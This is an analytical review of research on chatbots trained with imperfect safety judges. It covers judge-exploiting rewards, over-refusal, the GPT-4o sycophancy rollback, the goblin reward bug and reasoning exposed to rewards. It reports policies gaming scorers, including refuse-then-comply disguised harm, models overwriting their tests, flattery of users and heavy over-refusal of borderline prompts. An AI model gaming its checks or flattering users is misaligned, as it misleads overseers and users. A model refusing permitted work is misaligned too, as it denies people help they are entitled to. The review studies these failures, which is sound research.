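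The runs differed mainly in how they rewarded responses to harmful prompts. In the basic version, the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability of harm. A second version turned that probability into a yes-or-no reward. In other versions, WildGuard replaced Jev, or GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, judged some or all of the responses.

Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses without affecting the reward. If a reference judge called a response harmful and Jev confidently passed it, the response counted as passed harm. The researchers measured this in two ways:

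share = passed harm / all harmful responses to harmful prompts

amount = passed harm / all responses to harmful prompts

The amount is the share multiplied by the rate of harmful responses, so it can fall while the share rises. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 for four Llama runs, with Qwen3Guard as the reference.

| Reward | Harmful responses | Share that Jev confidently passed | Amount |
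|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Yes-or-no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Yes-or-no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. By gpt-oss-120b's labels, it fell in 10 of the 11. These runs cover both chatbots, and some include a helpfulness term. The share rose in nine of the 11 because training removed harm faster when Jev recognised it than when Jev missed it.

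With the yes-or-no reward, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed became significantly more common in both runs. In the second run they almost doubled, even though harmful responses overall fell by more than a third. HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, would not have revealed this increase, because the share of its requests that Llama fulfilled fell from 28.7% before training to about 16.5% in both runs.

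The increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points. These made up about a tenth of the harmful prompts, so most of the total increase came from the other prompts, where the increases of 1.1 and 1.2 points were not significant. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results, and gpt-oss-120b's judgments showed no significant change on the health prompts. Developers of health chatbots should therefore test for the effect rather than assume it.

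### Why a yes-or-no reward taught less

GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all eight responses in the group receive the same reward. With Llama, this happened in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts under the yes-or-no reward and in 70% to 75% under the probability reward. The share probably stayed high under the probability reward because Llama often gave nearly the same refusal eight times. With Qwen, only 40% of the groups gave no signal under the probability reward.

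A yes-or-no reward can hide differences in the probability of harm. In a hypothetical group of eight responses, Jev gives seven clear refusals a 1% probability of harm and one harmful answer a 7% probability. Under the yes-or-no reward, all eight get 1, so the policy learns nothing from them. Under the probability reward, each refusal gets 0.99 and the harmful answer gets 0.93. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Both are small here, so the harmful answer still gets an advantage of −2.65, and each refusal gets +0.38.

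A harmful answer that Jev confidently misses can therefore still score lower than a refusal if Jev is even more confident about the refusal. This may explain why the amount fell under one reward and rose under the other, although Lee and colleagues did not test the explanation. The same division can also work against safety. If Jev gave the harmful answer a probability of 0.5% instead of 7%, that answer's advantage would be +2.65.

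Lee and colleagues also call the yes-or-no signal oversized, because in groups with unequal rewards its standard deviation was about 0.41, compared with 0.06 for the probability reward. The larger size probably matters less than the missing signal, since dividing by the standard deviation removes most of the difference in scale.

The researchers compared the two forms of reward in only two runs of one chatbot, and did not try Jev's yes-or-no reward on Qwen. When GPT-4o mini's yes-or-no verdicts replaced Jev's probabilities, the amount rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant.

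### Helpfulness and refusals

A policy rewarded only for safety can become less useful. On harmless prompts, the basic version of the reward encouraged the policy not to refuse, but gave it nothing extra for a good answer. Another version added a helpfulness term, which was Jev's rating of how well the response fulfilled the request.

The next table gives results at the end of training, with the two runs separated by a slash. OR-Bench-Hard contains 1,319 prompts that test for over-refusal. The last column gives the share of comparisons on ordinary instructions in which gpt-oss-120b chose the trained chatbot over the untrained one.

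| Chatbot and reward | HarmBench requests fulfilled | OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | Wins over untrained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| Llama, probability | 4.0% / 15.3% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 22.7% / 34.1% |
| Llama, with helpfulness | 1.7% / 3.3% | 42.8% / 22.9% | 59.4% / 53.2% |
| Qwen, untrained | 24.0% | 17.9% | – |
| Qwen, probability | 5.3% / 4.7% | 47.8% / 76.9% | 16.8% / 19.7% |
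| Qwen, with helpfulness | 2.7% / 11.7% | 70.2% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 46.5% |

Adding the helpfulness term restored most of the performance lost on ordinary instructions. Llama even did better than before training. Longer answers can't explain this improvement, because its answers averaged about 310 tokens (words or pieces of words), down from 444 before training. In the two runs without the term, they averaged 183 and 283.

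The term did not reliably prevent over-refusal. In all four runs, Qwen refused more of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts after training than before, and up to three-quarters of them in the worst run. The training reward penalised refusals of borderline prompts, but evidently not enough to stop Qwen from refusing more often on this harder set. Lee and colleagues list over-refusal as an open problem.

Results also changed a lot during training. In one Llama run that used GPT-4o mini's verdicts, the chatbot fulfilled 73.0% of HarmBench requests at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300. In one of the basic Llama runs, the rate rose from 1.3% at step 200 to 15.3% at step 300. A developer who tested only one version from each run could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a reward.

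### What the human raters found

The amounts of passed harm depend on the reference judges, which also make mistakes. To check them, two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled Unsafe or Controversial. In the final human labels, only eight of the 60 were harmful (13.3%, with a 95% interval from 5.0% to 23.3%).

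The raters often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.21. When they did, the audit used one designated rater's label. Twenty of the 60 responses were marked harmful by at least one rater. Eight were counted as harmful, and the raters disagreed on all eight. By these counts, using the other rater's label would have raised the result from eight to at least 12. The audit shows that Qwen3Guard greatly overstated the harm that Jev passed, but not precisely by how much.

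The sample also suggests that the reference judges missed some harm. Of 83 non-refusals that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had classified as safe, humans evidently labeled two as harmful. Late in training, about 95% of the responses that both judges classified as safe were refusals, so that rate corresponds to roughly 0.1% of all the responses they both classified as safe at that stage.

This is small but not negligible. In the two audited runs, Qwen3Guard classified about 1% of responses to harmful prompts late in training as harm that Jev had passed. Human labels confirmed two of the 18 Unsafe cases in the sample, and applying that fraction to the 1% also gives roughly 0.1%. Qwen3Guard may therefore have missed about as much of the harm Jev passed as it correctly found, although each estimate rests on only two responses.

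The audit did not cover the runs with the yes-or-no reward, so the contrast between a falling and a rising amount depends on the reference judges. Nobody has checked whether people would label the additional passed responses as harmful.

### Rewards that leave something out

Lee and colleagues found that a reward for safety could reduce helpfulness. The opposite happened in an experiment with therapy chatbots by Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*. They trained Qwen3-4B in conversations with simulated patients. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, scored each conversation on nine therapeutic skills, such as understanding the patient, and checked for four safety failures. These were giving advice on medication and failing to address a crisis, abuse or serious difficulty with daily life. The reward was

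sum of nine skill scores − 0.1 × number of safety failures

The researchers converted each skill score from a seven-level scale, 0 to 6, to a range of 0 to 1. A safety failure therefore carried the same penalty as a 0.6-point drop in a single skill on the original scale.

Even this small penalty greatly reduced safety failures. Before training, the judge found 38% of the possible safety failures. Training with the penalty reduced this to 13%, while training on skill alone raised it to 43%. The penalty did not reduce skill, since the average score was 0.59 with it and 0.53 without it.

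Larger penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often made training unstable. Huang and colleagues connect this with rewards that fell below zero early on. Negative rewards alone are an unlikely cause, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and uses only the differences. But a larger penalty changes those differences, giving both failures and the judge's false alarms more weight relative to skill. In 116 expert-labelled conversations, the judge caught 61 of 71 safety failures but also raised 68 false alarms.

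Two therapists also found an improvement when they rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after it, without knowing which were which. By their labels, the failure rate fell from 38% to 20%, and the average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57. Both therapists were co-authors of the study, but an outside clinician who rated 20 conversations also scored the trained version much higher on skill.

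The therapists and the judge agreed on the failure rate before training. Afterwards, the rate was 20% according to the therapists and 13% according to the judge. We would expect a gap in this direction if the chatbot had learned to exploit some of the judge's mistakes. But the gap is about six labels out of 80, so it may be due to chance.

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) report a different gap. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist people who spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. The model had to answer each message fully, answer with limits or decline. A judge labelled each response by how far it complied, whether it contained useful information and how harmful it was. Without an additional term for length, the model moved towards short answers with almost no content.

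The scoring rules explain much of this. When the right action was to answer with limits, any harmless response that engaged with the topic earned full marks, however little it contained. A borderline response scored −0.5, and a harmful response or a flat refusal scored −1. Once a response had engaged harmlessly with the topic, adding detail could lower its score but not raise it.

Miah and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor that ranges from 0.7 for very short answers to 1 for answers at least as long as a reference answer. If a full-length answer has a probability b of being labelled borderline and is otherwise harmless, it earns 1 − 1.5b on average. This is more than the 0.7 for a very short answer only if b is below 20%. On topics where the judge marks more than a fifth of full-length answers as borderline, the chatbot would still earn more by giving very short answers.

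The complete training method reduced the average success rate across seven kinds of attack from 74.9% to 14.5%. The chatbot complied with 93.3% of harmless but sensitive requests, compared with 93.0% before training. The researchers measured attack success using GPT-5.2 and each attack's own judging method instead of the training judge, which makes the result more convincing. But they give no figures for the version without the length factor, so the size of the collapse is unknown.

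### An agent that rewrites instructions

In SafeCtrl-RL, the policy is the agent that revises the chatbot's instructions. It uses 36 numbers summarising recent scores and features of the user's request to estimate which of eleven kinds of revision will lead to the highest reward. One kind adds the unedited record of earlier attempts, another adds a summary, and a third compares good attempts with bad ones.

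Orme and colleagues tested the system with four small chatbots, two of them without the usual safety training. They used 600 prompts, 50 from each of twelve harm categories. The average score across the four chatbots rose from 0.305 without the system to 0.818 with it.

Nearly all of that gain came from repeated attempts with feedback. A fixed strategy that always added the unedited record of earlier attempts reached 0.807, and even the fixed strategy called "minimal" reached 0.791. Learning which strategy to use added 0.011 over the best fixed one.

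| Strategy | BlackSheep | DialoGPT | DeepSeek-R1 distilled | Evil-Alpaca | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.193 | 0.287 | 0.290 | 0.451 | 0.305 |
| Best fixed strategy overall | 0.935 | 0.567 | 0.781 | 0.945 | 0.807 |
| SafeCtrl-RL | 0.833 | 0.647 | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.818 |

The agent did better than this fixed strategy on two chatbots and worse on the other two. Its clearer benefit was speed, because it needed about 3.7 rounds per prompt while most fixed strategies needed 4.5 to 5.2. Orme and colleagues also compared it with five existing methods for improving prompts. Four of these scored below the chatbots with no safeguard, so beating them is weak evidence that the agent works well.

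The same evaluator guided the agent and graded the final responses, so any response it wrongly scored highly counted as a success. No independent judge or human rater checked how much of the rise from 0.305 to 0.818 was real improvement.

Orme and colleagues also report that much of the improvement remained after they removed the safeguard. But they left the best-scoring response in the conversation and told the chatbot to maintain the same standard. This shows that a chatbot can follow a good example, not that its behaviour has changed permanently. BlackSheep's reported scores are also inconsistent. Its average was 0.676, but 90.5% of its responses supposedly scored at least 0.8, which would put the average at 0.72 or higher.

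### Random errors and errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Before these experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had studied the effects of imperfect rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They took policies trained on a learned reward model and scored the results with another reward model, which they treated as the gold standard. Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's reward keeps rising although its real quality has stopped improving or is getting worse. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, it followed predictable scaling laws, according to Lee and colleagues.

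Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions in a mathematics experiment, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, so this tolerance varies between models.

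Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues built an arithmetic checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. The policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Policies can also learn to exploit such errors when researchers haven't planted them. Some language-model judges approve answers just because they begin like reasoning. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten mathematics runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, which the policy settled on within about 170 steps.

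Whether a model learns to cheat also depends on the starting policy. In a separate set of experiments, eight models could overwrite the tests that checked their code, but only two learned to do so without prior examples. The survey also finds that such cheating returns most easily when models rarely earn rewards honestly. A policy that rarely solves the task has more to gain from cheating.

### How far the evidence applies to dialogue

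Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. In mathematics, researchers can compare the reward with a known correct answer, so they can see when a policy's accuracy falls while its reward rises. In dialogue, they must instead rely on another judge or on people, who may disagree about what counts as harmful.

The clearest dialogue example of a learnable error comes from the Llama runs in which Lee and colleagues used WildGuard as the judge. Harmful responses that WildGuard passed became more common in both runs, according to gpt-oss-120b's labels, and one of the increases, from 0.95% to 2.01%, was significant. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then complied. As in the "Certainly" experiment, the opening words improved the score of a bad answer.

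Qwen3Guard would not have revealed the problem. It labelled only 18 of 310 such late responses Unsafe, and by its labels the overall rate of harmful responses fell from 8.8% to 0.4% in the same run. However, no human checked the responses, and gpt-oss-120b may have overstated the harm.

Even in these runs, training did not collapse as it did in some mathematics experiments, probably because a model can more easily earn a high safety score without exploiting the scorer. A model that can't solve an equation may get a higher score from a trick than from an honest attempt, but almost any chatbot can refuse a harmful request and get a nearly perfect safety score. The easiest way to raise that score is therefore to refuse more often or say less. If this is right, over-refusal and empty answers should be more common than disguised harm. Qwen's refusals and the short answers in *TRACE* fit that prediction.

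The survey also covers some training on judges' ratings of open-ended answers, which is closer to dialogue. In one study, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Lee and colleagues stopped after 300 steps, so their runs may have been too short to reveal every weakness.

Each set-up also had only two runs. If a reward causes a failure in half of all runs, as in the ten-run mathematics experiment, there is a one-in-four chance that neither run will show it.

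When a model was trained on medical checklists with a weak judge, the share of newly credited items that its answers did not really satisfy grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, the share showed no such growth. Yet when other judges compared answers without the checklist, they still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the checklist more accurately, but the checklist evidently left out things that made an answer good.

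The distinction between random and learnable errors probably applies to dialogue, but the numbers from mathematics don't, so nobody can use them to estimate how often a judge has to miss a disguised refusal before a chatbot learns to write one.

### Remedies and what researchers tested them on

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as a second judge for the responses about which Jev was uncertain. In the human-labelled sample, it flagged seven of the nine harmful responses in this group, but also 58% of the harmless ones. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol flagged eight of the nine and 26% of the harmless ones, but the researchers did not train with it.

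Adding GPT-4o mini as a second judge during training did not clearly make Llama safer, and it made over-refusal worse. With both judges, Llama refused 49.7% and 39.3% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts in the two runs, compared with 25.6% and 15.7% when Jev judged alone. A second judge with many false alarms penalises the chatbot for harmless answers to the prompts where the right response is hardest to recognise.

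The second judge didn't help with Jev's confident mistakes either, because the gate never sent it those responses. Sending them would not have solved the problem. Of the ten responses that Jev confidently passed but the human labels marked as harmful, GPT-4o mini caught none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one. The human raters had disagreed on all ten, so a stronger judge might do better on clearer cases, but this test provides no evidence that it would.

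A related approach combines the verdicts of several judges, and some methods account for judges making similar mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers have tested these methods only on fixed responses, not as a source of reward.

The best evidence for replacing a yes-or-no reward with a graded one is Lee and colleagues' comparison on Llama, which tested a full probability against a single cut-off but did not test rewards with three or five levels. Huang and colleagues and Miah and colleagues both used graded rewards, but neither compared them with yes-or-no versions. A developer who already has a probability has good reason to use it, since rounding it discards information and saves no work. No one has tested whether it's worth building a graded score for a judge that returns only verdicts.

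A graded reward also can't remove a mistake in the ranking. If the judge scores disguised harm above a plain refusal, the policy will learn to prefer disguised harm even with finer scores. WildGuard's reward was also a probability, and the amount of harm that passed still rose, according to one reference judge's labels.

**Retraining the judge.** Developers can look for phrases that fool a judge and train it to reject them. In one mathematics experiment in the survey, this cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers from 655 to 42 over ten training runs. But a new search found other phrases that still fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. The survey's evidence for retraining comes from a single pairing of policy and judge. In dialogue, the obvious counterpart is to train a guard model on responses that refuse first and comply afterwards.

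Lee and colleagues audited responses only at the end of training, so they could estimate how much harm the evaluator still passed as safe, but not whether that amount had grown. Huang and colleagues had people rate conversations from before and after training. The ratings showed a change, but they were not repeated during training.

Detecting a change in rare harm takes many labels. People would have to label about 1,100 random responses at each of the two points to have an 80% chance of noticing that harmful responses that the evaluator passed had doubled from 2% to 4% of responses. Qwen3Guard's overstatement of harm suggests the true rates might be an eighth of those, in which case people would have to label over 9,000 responses at each point.

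Auditors can reduce the work by concentrating on responses that the training judge passes and a reference judge flags. Lee and colleagues drew 60 of their 200 responses from this group. They also needed the sample of responses that both judges had rated safe, to find any harm that both had missed.

The closest test of repeated checks during training comes from Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, where a perfect checker sometimes replaced the faulty one. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to make policies that had stopped improving, but not collapsed, learn slowly. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and the policy still kept producing the trigger. In runs the size of Lee and colleagues', with 256 responses per step, people would have to label 7,680 responses to check every tenth step and 38,400 to check every second step.

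## What deployed systems show

Few people use the small open models in these training experiments, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use similar scores to train or test chatbots with many millions of users. All three have published some of their results. Outsiders can't repeat the training runs, so the strength of the evidence depends on what each company chose to compare.

### Safe-completion training

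The fullest account concerns GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues describe safe-completion training, which rewards the most helpful answer within the safety rules instead of a correct decision to comply or refuse.

Training starts with example answers from a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. The model receives a user's request and OpenAI's written policy for that type of content. It must choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. A judge removes the unsafe answers, and the chatbot then learns to imitate the rest without seeing the policy.

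In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, Yuan and colleagues multiply the scores from two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The safety score falls as violations become more severe. An answer can earn a helpfulness score by carrying out the task or by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives. A chatbot can therefore earn a high reward on a dangerous request only by declining it well.

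OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old version forbade anything close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one forbids answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. The chatbot may now describe in broad terms how thieves steal cars, for example, but it should refuse to give even general information if a user states a clear intent to do harm.

### A controlled pair and a released pair

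Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. For the controlled pair, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, keeping the architecture, the amount of safety training and all other data the same. The released pair was o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and the reasoning version of GPT-5. These two also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so a better result for GPT-5 could have many causes.

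Even comparing the controlled pair doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The safe-completion version learned from different example answers as well as a different reward, and Yuan and colleagues report no version with only one of these changes. They also don't specify whether both versions learned the new policy on illicit behaviour. The comparison is evidence for the combined changes, but it doesn't show how much the product formula contributed.

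The researchers tested all four models on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour, and collected four responses to each. A prompted reasoning model classified the requests as benign, malicious or dual-use (the user's intent was unclear) and graded the responses. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on the others. In the released pair, GPT-5 was safer on every kind of request, by 9 percentage points on dual-use and 10 on malicious requests.

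Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled pair. Part of this increase comes from the scale's wording. A bare refusal gets 1, a refusal with safety education gets 2, and one with useful alternatives gets 3. A model that learns to add alternatives can therefore gain two points without doing anything the user asked for. OpenAI wanted this behaviour, but the grade doesn't show that the alternatives were useful to the people who sent the requests.

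Another prompted grader, which did not receive the policy, rated how harmful each response was, based on the severity and likelihood of the harm. On 620 requests related to biological risk, high or moderate harm made up 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses and 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe responses to these requests, so the number of high- or moderate-harm responses fell proportionally more than their share did. However, these figures come from the released pair. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training left the safety rate on biology about the same and raised helpfulness by roughly half a point.

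The share of unsafe responses that are serious can fall just because a model makes more minor mistakes. If a model with 100 unsafe responses, 40 of them serious, adds 20 mild ones, the serious share drops from 40% to 33%, although the number of serious responses hasn't changed. Yuan and colleagues address this problem for their main set of requests by also measuring severity across all responses, where they again found a shift towards milder harm.

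In the controlled pair, the safe-completion version's one loss was on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, where it broke the rules slightly more often than the version with refusal training. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably low in severity. Some loss of this kind is predictable, because any background information added to a bare refusal might break a rule. A developer who cares most about openly malicious users could reasonably prefer the bare refusal.

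### Human reviewers

Language models gave all of these grades, and the safety grader applied OpenAI's content policies, as the reward did. Any kind of harm the policies omit could go unnoticed in both training and the results. Yuan and colleagues therefore recruited outside reviewers to compare responses to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of responses in random order, without knowing which model had written which. They rated safety from 0 to 3 by their own standards, without being given OpenAI's policies.

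| Human judgement | Controlled pair, refusal training | Controlled pair, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| More helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |
| Average safety rating | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when weighing safety and helpfulness together. These models received the lowest rating, "unsafe", a third less often in the controlled pair and half as often in the released pair.

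The gain in helpfulness is large, but the gain in safety is small. In the controlled pair, the average safety ratings are 4.9 standard errors apart. That would rule out chance if all the ratings were independent, but ratings of the same response are not. In the worst case, the five reviewers of each response always agreed and the standard error was calculated as if their ratings were independent. The true gap would then be 2.2 standard errors, which is still more than chance would usually produce.

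The human reviewers' ratings support the automatic graders' ranking of the models. But Yuan and colleagues report only averages, and estimating how often the graders miss harms or raise false alarms would require comparing the human and automatic verdicts on each response. Reviewers without specialist knowledge might also overlook a dangerous technical detail in a polite answer.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

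On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that included a change to the quality signal. It started to withdraw the update on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's full account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, so a fault in measuring quality became a safety problem.

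The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Some affected memory and the freshness of the data, and another added a reward computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

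OpenAI has not published the formula, but an invented weighted sum can illustrate how changes that seem harmless add up. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If the developer adds another signal with the same scores and weight as the ratings, reducing the main reward's weight to 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

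Most of the checks before release gave good results. Scores on OpenAI's fixed test sets generally looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI's measures in such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also just added to the reward. A model that has learned to earn good ratings will probably earn them in a trial too, so the trial was a poor way to discover that the ratings were the problem.

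The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users seeking harmful help, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release checks. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour or personality problems, even if user trials look good, and to giving its testers' impressions more weight. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI promised to weight long-term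 satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

The rollback is fairly strong evidence that the update as a whole caused the behaviour, which appeared with the update and ended when OpenAI restored the old model. But the rollback reversed every change at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train the same update without them, and it reports no such run. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

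### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a better-documented case, because the company examined the faulty reward directly. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in odd metaphors. Later models used such words even more.

The main clue came from a feature that let users choose ChatGPT's personality. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. If a general internet fashion for goblins had been the cause, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

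OpenAI then compared training responses that contained the words with other responses to the same task. Its reward for encouraging a nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. These responses may also have differed in other ways. A cleaner test would have been to add a mention of a goblin to existing responses and score them again, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did with apologies.

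The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where OpenAI had rewarded it. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop contributed, because developers reuse a model's responses as examples for further training. If the rewarded responses mention goblins more often, so do the examples, and the model becomes more likely to use the word in all its responses.

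OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI found many examples of them in the model's training data. The effects of a scoring error can apparently outlast the reward that caused them, because text from one model helps to train the next.

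Stray mentions of goblins do little harm and are easy to count. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident medical advice, developers would have no single word to search for, and the error could spread the same way for longer.

### Reasoning in the wrong place

A scorer can also receive text it was not meant to score. In safe-completion training, the reward models score only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which makes the reasoning less useful to people who check it for signs of misbehaviour.

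Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' written reasoning to the reward function more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the written reasoning for Claude Mythos, and that the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller amount in Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The 8% figure measures only exposure, and how much the models' reasoning changed depends on how the exposed text affected their scores.

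### Scorers that change between releases

Companies also revise their scorers on purpose, which makes results from different releases hard to compare. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports results from automatic safety tests that the company had refined to reduce false alarms and missed harms. It warns readers not to compare these results directly with those in earlier cards.

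The differences from Gemini 3 Pro are at most a third of a percentage point, and the card is unclear about whether an increase is good or bad. It defines the numbers as changes in performance, so an increase should be good. But it calls the two increases in the safety rows "non-egregious", which makes sense only if they are increases in violations.

Google DeepMind also had people review the flagged responses, and they found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false alarms or not egregious. This is one of the few public comparisons of automatic scores with human review at a large company, but it gives no numbers and groups the scorer's mistakes with real but minor violations. Because the reviewers checked only flagged content, they could find false alarms but not harmful responses that the scorer had missed.

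OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time. OpenAI's main measure is now the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which a model's response and actions stay within its safety policies. The company measures this rate on difficult conversations from real use, and lists older models beside the new one so that readers can compare them under the same conditions. Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on these tests.

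The choice of conversations may favour the newer model, however, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two models each fail on 5% of ordinary requests, but on different ones, a test built from the older model's failures would make the newer model look far safer. OpenAI notes that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, but this selection can also distort the comparison between models.

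Errors in the test set-up can go unnoticed until after publication. OpenAI misconfigured its evaluation of Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, and corrected the results nineteen days after releasing the card.

### Delay and cost

An evaluator that checks each response before the user receives it has to be fast. In SafeCtrl-RL, each call to the evaluator took 20.4 seconds, and a finished response took between 80 and 130 seconds. The learned strategy averaged 3.7 rounds and 89 seconds per response, so the evaluator would account for about 75 of those seconds. Orme and colleagues report that small local evaluators cut each round to less than a second in early tests, but give no figures for the accuracy of those evaluators.

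Training takes far more evaluator calls. The probability-only judge that Lee and colleagues used scored the 76,800 responses of a training run for about two dollars. At 20.4 seconds each, SafeCtrl-RL's evaluator would take 18 days to score that many one at a time, though a developer could make many calls at once. Scoring during training doesn't delay answers to users, because it happens before release, as it did with GPT-5's reward models.

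### Causes other than the reward

A deployed chatbot consists of a trained model plus its instructions and filters, and any of these can change an answer. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Someone who had used the model only on that website might have credited its training with the improvement.

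OpenAI avoids this confusion by running its safe-completion tests on GPT-6 Astra without the surrounding safeguards. The scores therefore reflect the model alone, but they don't measure how much harm reaches users. They also don't isolate the effect of the reward, because successive models differ in data and architecture too.

Watching a released system can show that a failure happens in real use, and sometimes which release introduced it. To trace the failure to one reward, a company needs a copy of the model trained without that reward, or at least needs to check directly what the reward scores highly, as in the goblin investigation. Outsiders normally don't have the training data or the scores.

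Public cases also overrepresent the errors that users complain about. OpenAI began searching for verbal habits such as "goblin" after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and it heard about the flattery within days. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions and gets them has no reason to complain, and may even press thumbs-up.
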